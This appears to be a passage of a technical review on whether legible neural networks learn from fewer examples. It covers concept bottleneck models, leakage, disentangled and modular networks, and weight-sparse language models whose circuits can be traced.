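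With full data, the labels helped on both tasks, but forcing predictions through the concepts added little on one and did harm on the other. Koh and colleagues left the multi-task model out of their other comparisons, including the one on subsets of the data. That model might also have managed with a quarter of the X-rays.

Opsahl and Antun took the idea further, aiming to improve performance without trying to keep the model legible. Their hybrid models predict the concepts but also have a path that bypasses them. They tested these models on subsets of the bird data and on ConceptShapes, a set of artificial images that each contain two shapes. The class is the pair of shapes, such as triangle and rectangle, and the concepts are features such as stripes, thick outlines and background colour. With 50 to 250 images per class, the hybrids were generally more accurate than both an ordinary network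 and a concept bottleneck.

ConceptShapes also lets the experimenter control how closely the concepts correlate with the classes. In the main experiment, each class had its own set of typical concepts, which appeared with 98% probability. When Opsahl and Antun made the concepts independent of the class, the hybrids did about as well as the ordinary network. With five informative concepts instead of nine, the hybrids' advantage shrank. One would expect both results if the gain comes from the information in the labels, and they are hard to explain by the architecture alone.

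The bird results are more puzzling. None of the concept models learned the attributes properly. On about half of the test images they got 15 or more of the 112 wrong, which Opsahl and Antun compare to random guessing, so the hybrids' advantage on birds didn't come from an accurate set of readable concepts. Ambiguous labels, which Opsahl and Antun blame, can't fully explain the errors, because the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues averaged about four mistakes on the same 112 attributes. Those networks adapted their image features to the birds, while Opsahl and Antun kept theirs frozen.

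The path that bypasses the concepts also makes any hybrid harder to correct. If a radiologist deletes a false bone spur from the concept list, the network may still respond to the spur through that path.

### What the labels cost

Suppose a hospital wants to match the accuracy of the standard knee model. It can train that model on 21,340 X-rays with one grade each, or train a bottleneck model on a quarter as many, 5,335, with a grade and ten ratings each. The bottleneck model requires 58,685 labels in total, 2.75 times as many as the standard model. It uses 16,005 fewer graded X-rays but adds 53,350 ratings, about 3.3 for each X-ray avoided.

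Which model's data cost less depends on the prices of examples and concept labels. If a new X-ray with its grade costs $50 and each concept rating costs $2 (both invented), the standard model's data cost about $1.07 million and the bottleneck's about $373,000. If the X-rays are already in an archive and each grade costs $5, with ratings still at $2, the standard model's data cost about $107,000 and the bottleneck's about $133,000. In general, a model that needs a fraction f of the standard model's examples and k concept labels on each saves money if one concept label costs less than (1 − f)/(fk) of the price of another example. Here that threshold is 0.75/2.5, or 30%. With 112 concepts and the same f, it would be under 3%.

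Koh and colleagues argue that this trade suits medicine because a new data point may require an expensive or invasive procedure, whereas a doctor already looking at an image can add a few ratings cheaply. Their own labels also took fewer than ten ratings per X-ray on average, because radiologists gave eight of the ten only to participants who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers entered zeros for everyone else.

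Crowdworkers judged 312 attributes on each of 11,788 bird photographs, about 3.7 million judgements in total. The majority vote and the removal of rare attributes reduced these to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes. A birder with a field guide could have filled in those 22,400 entries directly. Labelling whole classes takes little work because each label covers every image in the class, but for the same reason the labels add little about each image.

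### Leakage

A bottleneck whose score for wing colour also encodes leg colour gives better answers but is harder to interpret. Researchers call this extra information leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two forms of leakage, in which concept scores contain extra information about the answer or about other concepts.

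Koh and colleagues found a likely case in the knee data. Replacing a bottleneck's two most useful ratings with the true values normally cut its error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave the concept labels very little weight, replacing the predicted ratings with true ones made the error slightly larger. That model's grades must have depended on something in the scores other than the ratings. Opsahl and Antun rounded every predicted concept to 0 or 1, which removes the information in the fractions. On the bird data, their ordinary bottleneck became much less accurate, although its concept predictions were about as good as before.

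Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the problem is in the training objective. It rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more, so in principle one unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

To fix this, they penalized whatever the concept label couldn't account for. For a yes-or-no concept, the unit's target was +3 when the concept was present and −3 when it was absent, and the penalty grew with the squared distance from the target. They then trained models with deliberately incomplete lists of concepts. The last column shows accuracy with the strongest penalty.

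| Dataset | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (object shape) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shape) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts carry little information about the object's shape, yet the standard bottleneck identified it almost perfectly, so the information must have passed through units with unrelated names. Its 99.9% accuracy therefore doesn't show that legibility leaves accuracy intact here, because the listed concepts alone support only about 25%. On the birds, the strict version suggests that legibility lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, though these models had only 12 of the 27 groups of attributes.

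The paper's title is a slight overstatement. A standard bottleneck doesn't guarantee a limit on information beyond the listed concepts, but it can reduce that information in practice. On Shapes3D, the ordinary network's internal representation removed about 45% of the uncertainty about factors missing from the concept list, compared with 18% for the standard bottleneck and none for the strict one. On the bird data, the standard bottleneck made no difference.

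This objection applies less to the knee result than to the joint models. In sequential training, the part of the model that predicts the ratings is trained without the grade, so training doesn't push it to encode the grade in those ratings. Some leakage is still possible, because a predicted rating of 1.3 may reflect something in the X-ray that a whole number would not.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, it argues, so an accurate model that people can still correct often needs some leakage. It also argues that the evidence that leakage makes models less interpretable is often inconclusive, and that a suitable training objective can encourage a benign form. The paper seems right about accuracy, since an incomplete list limits how low a strict model's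 error can go. But if the accuracy comes from information outside the named concepts, comparing the model with an opaque one provides little evidence about how fast a network learns when it has to use the concepts as named.

### Bottlenecks with few or no annotations

Concept labels are rare outside research. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* because very few real datasets have such labels. Many recent bottlenecks therefore get their concepts from other models. A language model writes a list of phrases, such as "bright orange colour" for a goldfish. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, then scores how well each phrase fits each image, and a simple classifier predicts the answer from the scores.

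This replaces annotators with knowledge from earlier training, and the resulting concepts can be poor. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) measured concept quality with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every instance of a concept with no false alarms. When predicting gender from photographs of celebrities, an annotation-free bottleneck scored 0.99 on the answer but only 0.58 on the concepts. A conventional bottleneck with labels for every image scored 0.96 on the answer and 0.77 on the concepts. The annotation-free model would look better on accuracy alone, although its explanations are more often wrong.

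Debole and colleagues propose a compromise in which experts annotate 340 images and a statistical model extends their labels to images that a pretrained network represents similarly. In the bird dataset, this is 7% of the training set, or at most 38,080 attribute labels instead of roughly 540,000. The concepts scored 0.82 or 0.89, depending on the pretrained network, against 0.86 for a conventional bottleneck trained with every photograph annotated. Pretraining explains part of this result, because the conventional bottleneck didn't build on the same networks. Even so, experts can provide far fewer concept labels without the concept scores dropping much.

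### Opaque models on the same backbone

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) makes a claim about the sample efficiency of HypCBM, a model that uses the hierarchy among concepts, such as "dog" being a kind of "animal". HypCBM places concepts in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with its height. Each concept is a cone, wide for "animal" and narrow for "dog", and is active when the image falls inside it.

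LF-CBM is an annotation-free bottleneck that scores each concept separately. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, HypCBM reached 54.7% accuracy with a tenth of the training images, and LF-CBM reached 55.4% with all of them, when each could use only 20 concepts. With 1% of the images, HypCBM reached 43.4% and LF-CBM reached 30.2%.

This is good evidence that a better structural prior can make a legible model learn from fewer examples. It doesn't show that legible models learn faster than opaque ones, since both models are legible. Uyterlinde and colleagues also report an opaque model, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the features of the same backbone (the pretrained network underneath). With all the training images and no limit on the number of concepts, the probe did better on every dataset: 76.3% against 72.2% on CIFAR-100, 65.4% against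 58.1% on ImageNet, and 58.7% against 45.3% on the birds. They don't report a probe trained on a tenth of the images. The paper also describes HypCBM as rivalling models trained on 20 times more data, but that figure refers to the image–caption pairs used to pretrain the backbone, and the claim holds only when the models are limited to few concepts.

Other comparisons with full data show a smaller gap. *V2C-CBM* (2025) compares LaBo, an annotation-free bottleneck, with a linear probe on the same version of CLIP. The probe was ahead on nine of ten datasets, by an average of 1.7 percentage points across all ten. The two were level on ImageNet.

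Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) nearly closed the gap in *ANYBOTTLE*. They first trained an opaque classifier, the teacher, on a frozen backbone. Then they added features from a large sparse autoencoder pool to a bottleneck one at a time, looking each time for one that explains where the bottleneck still disagreed with the teacher. On six image datasets, the bottleneck averaged 0.4 points below the teacher with about 145 concepts. On two text tasks, sorting news articles by topic and classifying sentences in medical abstracts, it was within 0.2 points of the teacher with 100 concepts or fewer.

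A small set of discovered concepts can preserve nearly all of an opaque classifier's accuracy. But the method can't save any training, because someone has to train the opaque classifier first. Stammer and colleagues point out that if the classifier relies on a misleading shortcut, the bottleneck will copy it, though a short list of concepts makes the shortcut easier to notice.

Finding out which kind of model needs fewer examples requires testing both on the same backbone with different amounts of data. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this with a concept bottleneck and a linear probe. The bottleneck was ahead with very few labelled images per class and slightly behind with more. On everyday objects, it did well with up to eight images per class. On finer distinctions, it led only with the smallest samples, and the probe pulled ahead with more images, especially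 on flowers and birds. Theory predicts this crossover when the concept list is incomplete.

The bottleneck's early lead over a linear probe in such experiments comes partly from information that a language model had already learned from text, which the probe lacks. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), the paper that introduced LaBo, compared random initial weights between concepts and classes with weights supplied by a language model. The language model's weights helped most when there were few images, because the images then gave little indication of which concepts mattered.

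## Experiments with modular and disentangled networks

Concept labels are expensive, so researchers have also tried to build legible networks without them. Some train a network to represent each cause of variation in its data separately, while others divide the network's work among modules. Structure often speeds up learning in these experiments when someone who knows the task supplies it, but it helps much less when the network has to find it.

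### One variable for each factor

Computer-generated pictures of an object in a room can differ in what researchers call factors of variation, such as the object's shape, its size and the colour of the wall. A network's representation of a picture is the list of numbers it computes from the pixels. The representation is disentangled if each factor has its own number, and a change in one factor changes only that number. A person who knows which number belongs to which factor can read the picture's contents off the list.

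Most methods for learning disentangled representations without labels are variants of the variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, a decoder reconstructs the image from them, and training penalises poor reconstructions. The variants add or strengthen a penalty that pushes the numbers to vary independently.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that assuming the underlying factors are independent is not enough to recover them from images alone. Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent, follow the same bell curve and contain the same information, but each mixes both factors. A model trained only on images can't identify which pair is the original.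 The theorem extends this to independent continuous factors in general, so a method can succeed only if its built-in assumptions suit the data.

The same paper trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and seven image datasets, with 50 random starting points for each combination. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors, so a developer who wants a disentangled model may need some labels.

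### Two tests of sample efficiency

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed to learn a later task. They trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher efficiency.

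van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used a harder task and got a more positive result. Their puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual IQ test. Eight pictures fill a three-by-three grid except for the last place, and the network chooses the missing picture from six candidates. In each row, between one and three factors stay constant, such as the colour of the wall. The network has to work out which ones and pick the picture that continues the pattern.

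| | Locatello and colleagues | van Steenkiste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | More than 12,000, on seven datasets | 360, on two datasets |
| Later task | Name the factors in one image | Complete a puzzle made of several images |
| Measure | Accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000 | Accuracy at seven points between 1,000 and 100,000 training steps |
| Result | No reliable gain in efficiency | Higher accuracy early in training, with little advantage by the end |

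The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. To name the wall colour in one picture, a classifier only has to find some combination of the numbers that predicts it. In a puzzle, the network has to detect that the wall colour is the same in three pictures while other things change. If wall colour has its own number, that number stays constant across the row, but if the representation mixes wall colour with size and shape, all the numbers may change and the network has to separate the factors before comparing them.

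The efficiency ratio can also be misleading. Suppose one representation gives 60% accuracy with 100 examples and 90% with 10,000, and another gives 40% and 50%. Dividing the first accuracy by the second gives 0.67 and 0.8, so the worse representation gets the better efficiency score. Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled representations tended to give higher accuracy on several datasets. They didn't count this as a benefit of disentanglement because some disentanglement scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains.

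Van Steenkiste and colleagues saw the clearest advantage of disentanglement in the first 20,000 steps, which they call the few-sample regime, though at 32 new puzzles per step that is already 640,000 puzzles. By 100,000 steps, or 3.2 million puzzles, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better. Even early on, only some of the disentanglement scores predicted accuracy well. The step counts don't include training the encoders.

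Later work supports the idea that the benefit comes early and fades with more data. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment, this time with a weakly supervised encoder, and again found a gain only at low sample sizes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, concludes more cautiously that disentanglement doesn't "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

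### Modules given and modules learned

An experimenter can give a modular network the correct division of labour and measure how much that helps. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) does this with about 20,000 models on artificial tasks. Each task has between 2 and 32 rules, and each input comes with a label for the rule that applies. In the simplest version, each rule is a different weighted sum of two inputs, so the same inputs can give different answers under different rules.

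The experiments compared four designs. A monolithic network has no modules. A modular network has one module per rule, and each module computes an answer and a score for how much that answer should count. A variant of the modular network chooses modules from the rule label alone, so other inputs can't affect the choice. In the fourth design, the experimenters assign one module to each rule in advance. All four designs receive the rule label, so networks with assigned modules get no extra input. Their advantage is that they don't have to learn how to use the label.

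Networks with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Their lead was largest when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn how to divide the work usually beat monolithic networks, but often only slightly. With few rules, monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

The learned modules often failed to specialise. In one example with four modules, one was never active and another handled two rules. This problem, called collapse, got worse with more rules, which is when specialisation would have helped most. Choosing modules from the rule label alone reduced collapse somewhat. A collapsed network is less legible because a reader can't match each module to one rule. Mittal and colleagues gave every network unlimited new data, so they did not test whether modules help when a small dataset has to be reused.

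This fits the results of Boopathy and colleagues, whose modular networks also depended on finding the right modules.

### Learning the same function twice

A modular solution should also let a network reuse its parts. If it has learned to add, it could apply the same adder wherever a sum comes up, and every sum in the data would help train that adder. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether ordinary networks do this. After training a network, they froze its weights and searched for the smallest subset that could still do a particular job.

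Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network and a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, to compute both a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two tasks are identical except for where the numbers enter and leave the network. The researchers then removed every weight needed for the first sum. In the feedforward network, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the second was still 94%. In the recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. Both networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights.

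Networks did separate different functions to some extent. When a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, its hidden layers used partly different weights for the two operations. Whether weights were shared seemed to depend more on where information entered and left the network than on whether the computation was the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary networks have no separate mechanism for moving information. To reuse an adder for two pairs of numbers, a network would have to carry both pairs to it in the same format, using the same kind of weights that do the arithmetic.

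They found similar behaviour on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into actions. Some weights were used only for particular combinations of commands, even though the same rules governed the other combinations. They argue that reuse should "vastly improve data efficiency". This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a network that reuses its adder and counting the examples saved.

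### Hard-coding the right modules

If learned modules are the weak point, building in the correct ones should help a lot. *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) tested this on formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*.

Their main comparison used ReLU networks, which approximate a curved function with flat pieces. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the error to about a quarter, but with d inputs it takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of parameters. With six inputs, a tenfold reduction in error takes 1,000 times as many parameters. But a formula such as x₁ × x₂ × x₃ breaks down into steps that each combine two numbers. If a network uses this structure, its error should shrink as though d were 2, so a tenfold reduction would take only ten times as many parameters.

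Dense networks usually followed this better rate, at least at smaller sizes. To test whether modularity was the reason, Michaud and colleagues built networks with a separate small network for each operation in the formula, connected in the right order. These performed and scaled much like dense networks of the same depth, with only a slight advantage. This suggests that a dense network can get most of the benefit of a modular solution without having a modular structure built in.

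Michaud and colleagues infer from the matching error curves that the dense networks discovered the modular structure. This evidence is indirect, and the curves could also match because imperfect optimisation held back both kinds of network. They also compared error at a given number of parameters, whereas Boopathy and colleagues, who found much larger gains from correct modules, counted training examples. A prior could greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs without greatly reducing the number of parameters.

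*I Have an Attention Bridge to Sell You* (2024) compared modular translation systems with an ordinary transformer at matched compute. Some of the modular systems had a shared "bridge" between the part that reads a sentence and the part that writes the translation. In most cases, the ordinary transformer did as well as the best modular system or better. The exception was a design with one reading module for all languages and a separate writing module for each. The experiments were small, and the paper leaves open whether the result would hold with larger models or more languages.

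### Training for modularity

Other researchers train an ordinary network with a penalty that favours modular solutions. They mainly want legible networks, so the question is how much the penalty hurts learning.

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) borrows an idea from brains, where long connections take up space and energy. In brain-inspired modular training, each neuron has a position, and the loss includes a penalty for each connection equal to its length times the absolute value of its weight. Unneeded connections shrink towards zero, and neurons that work together end up close together. Gradual changes can leave two neurons stuck on the wrong sides of the network, so the method also tries swapping the most important neurons with others in the same layer, every 200 steps in most of the experiments.

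The resulting networks are easy to read. When one output depended on two of the inputs and a second output depended on the other two, the network split into two visibly separate parts. Another network, trained on addition modulo 59, formed three modules that worked together in a way that somewhat resembled voting. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

| Task | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired training |
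|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Nested formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Inferring a slope from one example (loss) | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the tasks scored by accuracy, although the digit network makes a third more mistakes. On two of the formula tasks, the loss is still small but about 8 and 11 times higher, which would matter to a scientist who needs a precise fit. The swaps also add computation, although every experiment ran on a laptop-class processor in two hours or less. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, where a network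 learns by trial and error.

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) divided the neurons in a layer into four groups and used a simpler penalty that encouraged the network to keep its weights within groups. With ordinary training, even a split into two groups left only about 60% of the weight within groups, compared with 50% for a random split. After one epoch of ordinary training and ten with the penalty, 99% of the weight was within the four groups, and accuracy was similar to the original network's. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits for recognising each class had 61% more parameters on average than the modular network's.

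The 2024 paper also reported that the groups specialised, including one that was largely responsible for trucks. A follow-up, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), found that groups of neurons in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks specialised too. The penalty had therefore made the groups independent without making them more specialised.

Results on language models were worse. When the team fine-tuned Gemma, a small Google model, on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised in any category of question, and the modular version performed worse than the ordinary one. For 80% of the samples given to a modular version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, no single group could predict the right answer alone. The paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". It still claims that modularity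 makes circuits smaller, but it tested this only on small image networks. It also says that overall performance did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemma result.

The 2025 paper gives a reason to expect modularity to reduce performance somewhat. When a layer's groups don't exchange information, each has to store its features in its own smaller space, and the number of features that fit in overlapping directions falls exponentially. This is the same loss of room for superposition that supports the tax view. Both teams mainly compare finished models, so their results show how much modular training reduces final performance but provide little evidence about how quickly the networks learn.

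### New combinations of familiar parts

Recent work has mostly tested whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar features, such as a red cube after training on red balls and blue cubes. This is closely related to sample efficiency, because a network that treats shape and colour separately might learn all 100 combinations of 10 shapes and 10 colours after training on only a fraction of them.

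More data alone doesn't teach networks to generalize to unseen combinations. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on unseen combinations, and adding examples of the same combinations was not enough to fix this. Training on a greater variety of combinations helped, even with the same total number of examples. Larger models don't reliably help either. *COGITAO* (2025) found no significant improvement on visual reasoning tasks when models trained on 100,000 examples grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, though even the largest of these models are tiny.

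That leaves room for a structural prior to help, and *THEIA* (2026) tests whether one does, using a network with four hand-designed modules for a logic in which statements can be true, false or unknown. To find out how much the modules contributed, the paper replaced them with other networks and kept the rest of the system and the training procedure the same. A tuned transformer also generalised to longer chains of reasoning steps than it had trained on, so the modules were not necessary for this. Another transformer, trained at the learning rate used for the other models, never got past about 43% accuracy, the level reached by guessing from answer frequencies. The modules would have looked essential if the paper had compared them only with that transformer.

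*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, a model that handles unseen combinations of factors perfectly must represent different factors along directions at right angles to each other. The paper also cites earlier evidence that versions of CLIP with more disentangled representations do better on unseen pairs of adjectives and objects. This suggests that good generalisation and separable structure go together, but it doesn't show that imposing the structure makes a model learn faster. Such a model might also be hard to read, since its individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

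## Language models trained with most weights at zero

When Golechha and colleagues trained language models to be modular, the models became no easier to understand. Weight sparsity has worked better. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described language models with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000, in which they could follow some computations from input to output. These models need extra compute, but much of it probably goes to multiplying by zero, so it is poor evidence about whether sparse models need more data.

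### Training and pruning

Most of the models have eight layers, resemble OpenAI's GPT-2 and process up to 256 tokens at a time. Larger OpenAI models generated the training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple Python code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python.

At each training step, the optimiser first updates every weight, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A weight at zero can become nonzero if an update moves it far enough from zero to displace another, so the set of connections can keep changing.

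Training starts with every weight free to be nonzero. The share of nonzero weights then falls steadily and reaches its target halfway through training, or after 80% of training in the largest, sparsest models. The procedure leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons go dead (stop affecting the output). It also keeps only the strongest quarter of activations at most points in the network.

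To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues give every node a switch, then train the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. This training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node that stays on. They usually aim for a task loss of 0.15, at which the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86%. Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, since that determines which code comes next.

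### Following a circuit

The circuit that closes a string has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, so it can be followed completely. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another encodes its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The head selects where to copy from by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. In this circuit the query is practically constant and the key comes from the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quote whichever type it is.

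A person can also check what else these parts do, because the two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to this circuit. In an ordinary network 2,048 units wide, a single neuron has 4,096 connections.

Other circuits are harder to trace. The one that counts nested brackets has six main channels with 283 connections, and the simplified account leaves out parts that add 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues could still use the account to predict mistakes. Besides the error on long lists, they correctly predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested.

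### Smaller circuits and weaker predictions

On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

Zeroing more weights in a network of fixed size makes it more legible but worse at prediction. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them. They describe keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved problem.

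Training on more tokens reduced the loss but generally made the circuits larger. A developer who trains a sparse model longer to match a dense model's loss may therefore lose some legibility. The study matches models on loss, not on training data, so it can't show whether sparsity makes learning more or less sample-efficient.

### Where the extra compute goes

The estimated overhead of 100 to 1,000 times applies to both training and running the models. Gao and colleagues list several causes but don't say how much each contributes.

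Part of the problem is hardware. Graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered through a matrix. On Nvidia's H100, Tensor Cores perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that can skip individual zeros. Gao and colleagues found that the flexible units were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. They argue that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because delivering each weight separately would take extra space for wiring.

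The training method also limits how much computation and memory sparsity can save. Each training step involves three large multiplications of about equal size: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to calculate how each weight should change. Sparse weights can shorten the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the method needs the full result to decide which missing connections to restore. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast. The optimiser also stores running averages for every weight, and discarding most of these made the models worse.

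Some of the compute produces little benefit because many neurons go dead and because, the team believes, the method searches inefficiently among possible sets of connections. These are faults of the current procedure, and the team thinks its optimisation problems can be solved. The long dense phase at the start of training may also be avoidable, since some schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps ended with similar loss.

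The remaining disadvantage comes from the constraint itself. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, in which case a network that avoids it would perform worse even with ideal hardware and training. Research on using sparsity to save compute gives a better idea of how large this effect is.

### Scaling laws for sparse models

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 image models with between none and 87.5% of their weights at zero. They found that loss follows

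L = (a(1 − S)ᵇ + c) × N^(−d) + (e/D)ᶠ + g.

Here S is the share of weights at zero, N is the number of nonzero weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The first term falls as the model gets larger, the second falls as it sees more data, and g is the loss that remains however large the model gets and however much data it sees.

Sparsity appears only in the first term. It makes each nonzero weight more useful, perhaps because the choice of which weights are zero also carries information, but it doesn't change how loss falls with more data. In sparse recovery, by contrast, a preference for few inputs reduces the number of examples needed.

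The table compares sparse language models to a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights and the same training data. The last two columns are calculated using the paper's formulas for its training schedule, in which pruning begins a quarter of the way through training and ends three quarters of the way through.

| Weights at zero | Size of the dense model with equal loss | Training compute if hardware skips zeros | Training compute if it doesn't |
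|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59× | 1.38× | 2× |
| 75% | 2.16× | 2.13× | 4× |
| 87.5% | 2.63× | 3.63× | 8× |

A dense model 2.16 times as large takes 2.16 times as much compute to train on the same data. If hardware skipped every zero, training the 75% sparse model would therefore take about as much compute as training its dense equivalent. The 50% sparse model would take about 14% less compute than its equivalent, and the 87.5% sparse model 38% more. If hardware processes the zeros, the 50%, 75% and 87.5% sparse models take about 1.3, 1.9 and 3 times as much compute as their equivalents.

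Hardware can skip zeros more easily when they follow a fixed pattern, but the pattern reduces the benefit of sparsity. With one nonzero weight in every group of four, a sparse model matched a dense model with only 1.62 times as many nonzero weights, compared with 2.16 times without the fixed pattern.

In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) trained four pairs of language models, each with a dense model and a sparse one that ended with between 20% and 80% of its weights at zero. Both models in a pair saw the same number of tokens and had the same number of active weights when averaged over training. Their final losses were similar, and the result held in a larger test with more than a billion parameters. By this measure, sparsity neither sped up nor slowed down learning, but it produced a smaller final model. The paired models used equal compute only in theory, because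 the team's software still processed the zeros.

The answer depends on whether one compares models by nonzero weights or total weights. A model with 400 million weights, 75% of them zero, has 100 million nonzero weights and performs like a dense model with 216 million. It therefore learns more from the same data than a dense model with 100 million weights, but less than one with 400 million.

These results come from training on fresh data. Frantar and colleagues suspect that sparsity would be more useful when scarce data have to be repeated, since dense models would then overfit more easily, but they didn't test this. Neither study measured legibility. Their sparsest main models keep 125 of every 1,000 weights, compared with about one in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. When Frantar and colleagues kept only one weight in 64 (about 16 in 1,000), they sometimes saw slightly worse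 performance, which they attribute to imperfect pruning and optimisation.

A rough calculation connects these results to the OpenAI estimate. Suppose a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000 performs like a dense model with three times as many weights as it has nonzero ones. The factor of three is a guess, slightly above the highest figure in the table. If the hardware processes all the zeros, running the model takes about 330 times as much arithmetic (1,000/3) as running its dense equivalent, which is within OpenAI's estimated range. Hardware that skipped every zero but ran at a sixteenth of the speed would reduce the overhead to between five and six times. On these assumptions, multiplying by zero accounts for most of the computation needed to run the model, and the limits of a sparse network account for much less.

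### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can be small and readable without describing what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third task, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller.

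Drori then used pruning to look for a circuit for a nonsense rule. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the next word had to be "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. A model trained on stories would not be expected to learn this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for choosing correctly between "he" and "she" had about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently build a circuit from parts that do something else in the full model.

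Another test used openings such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by picking the opposite of the second's. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that picked the opposite of the second name's gender and was nearly always wrong on same-gender prompts.

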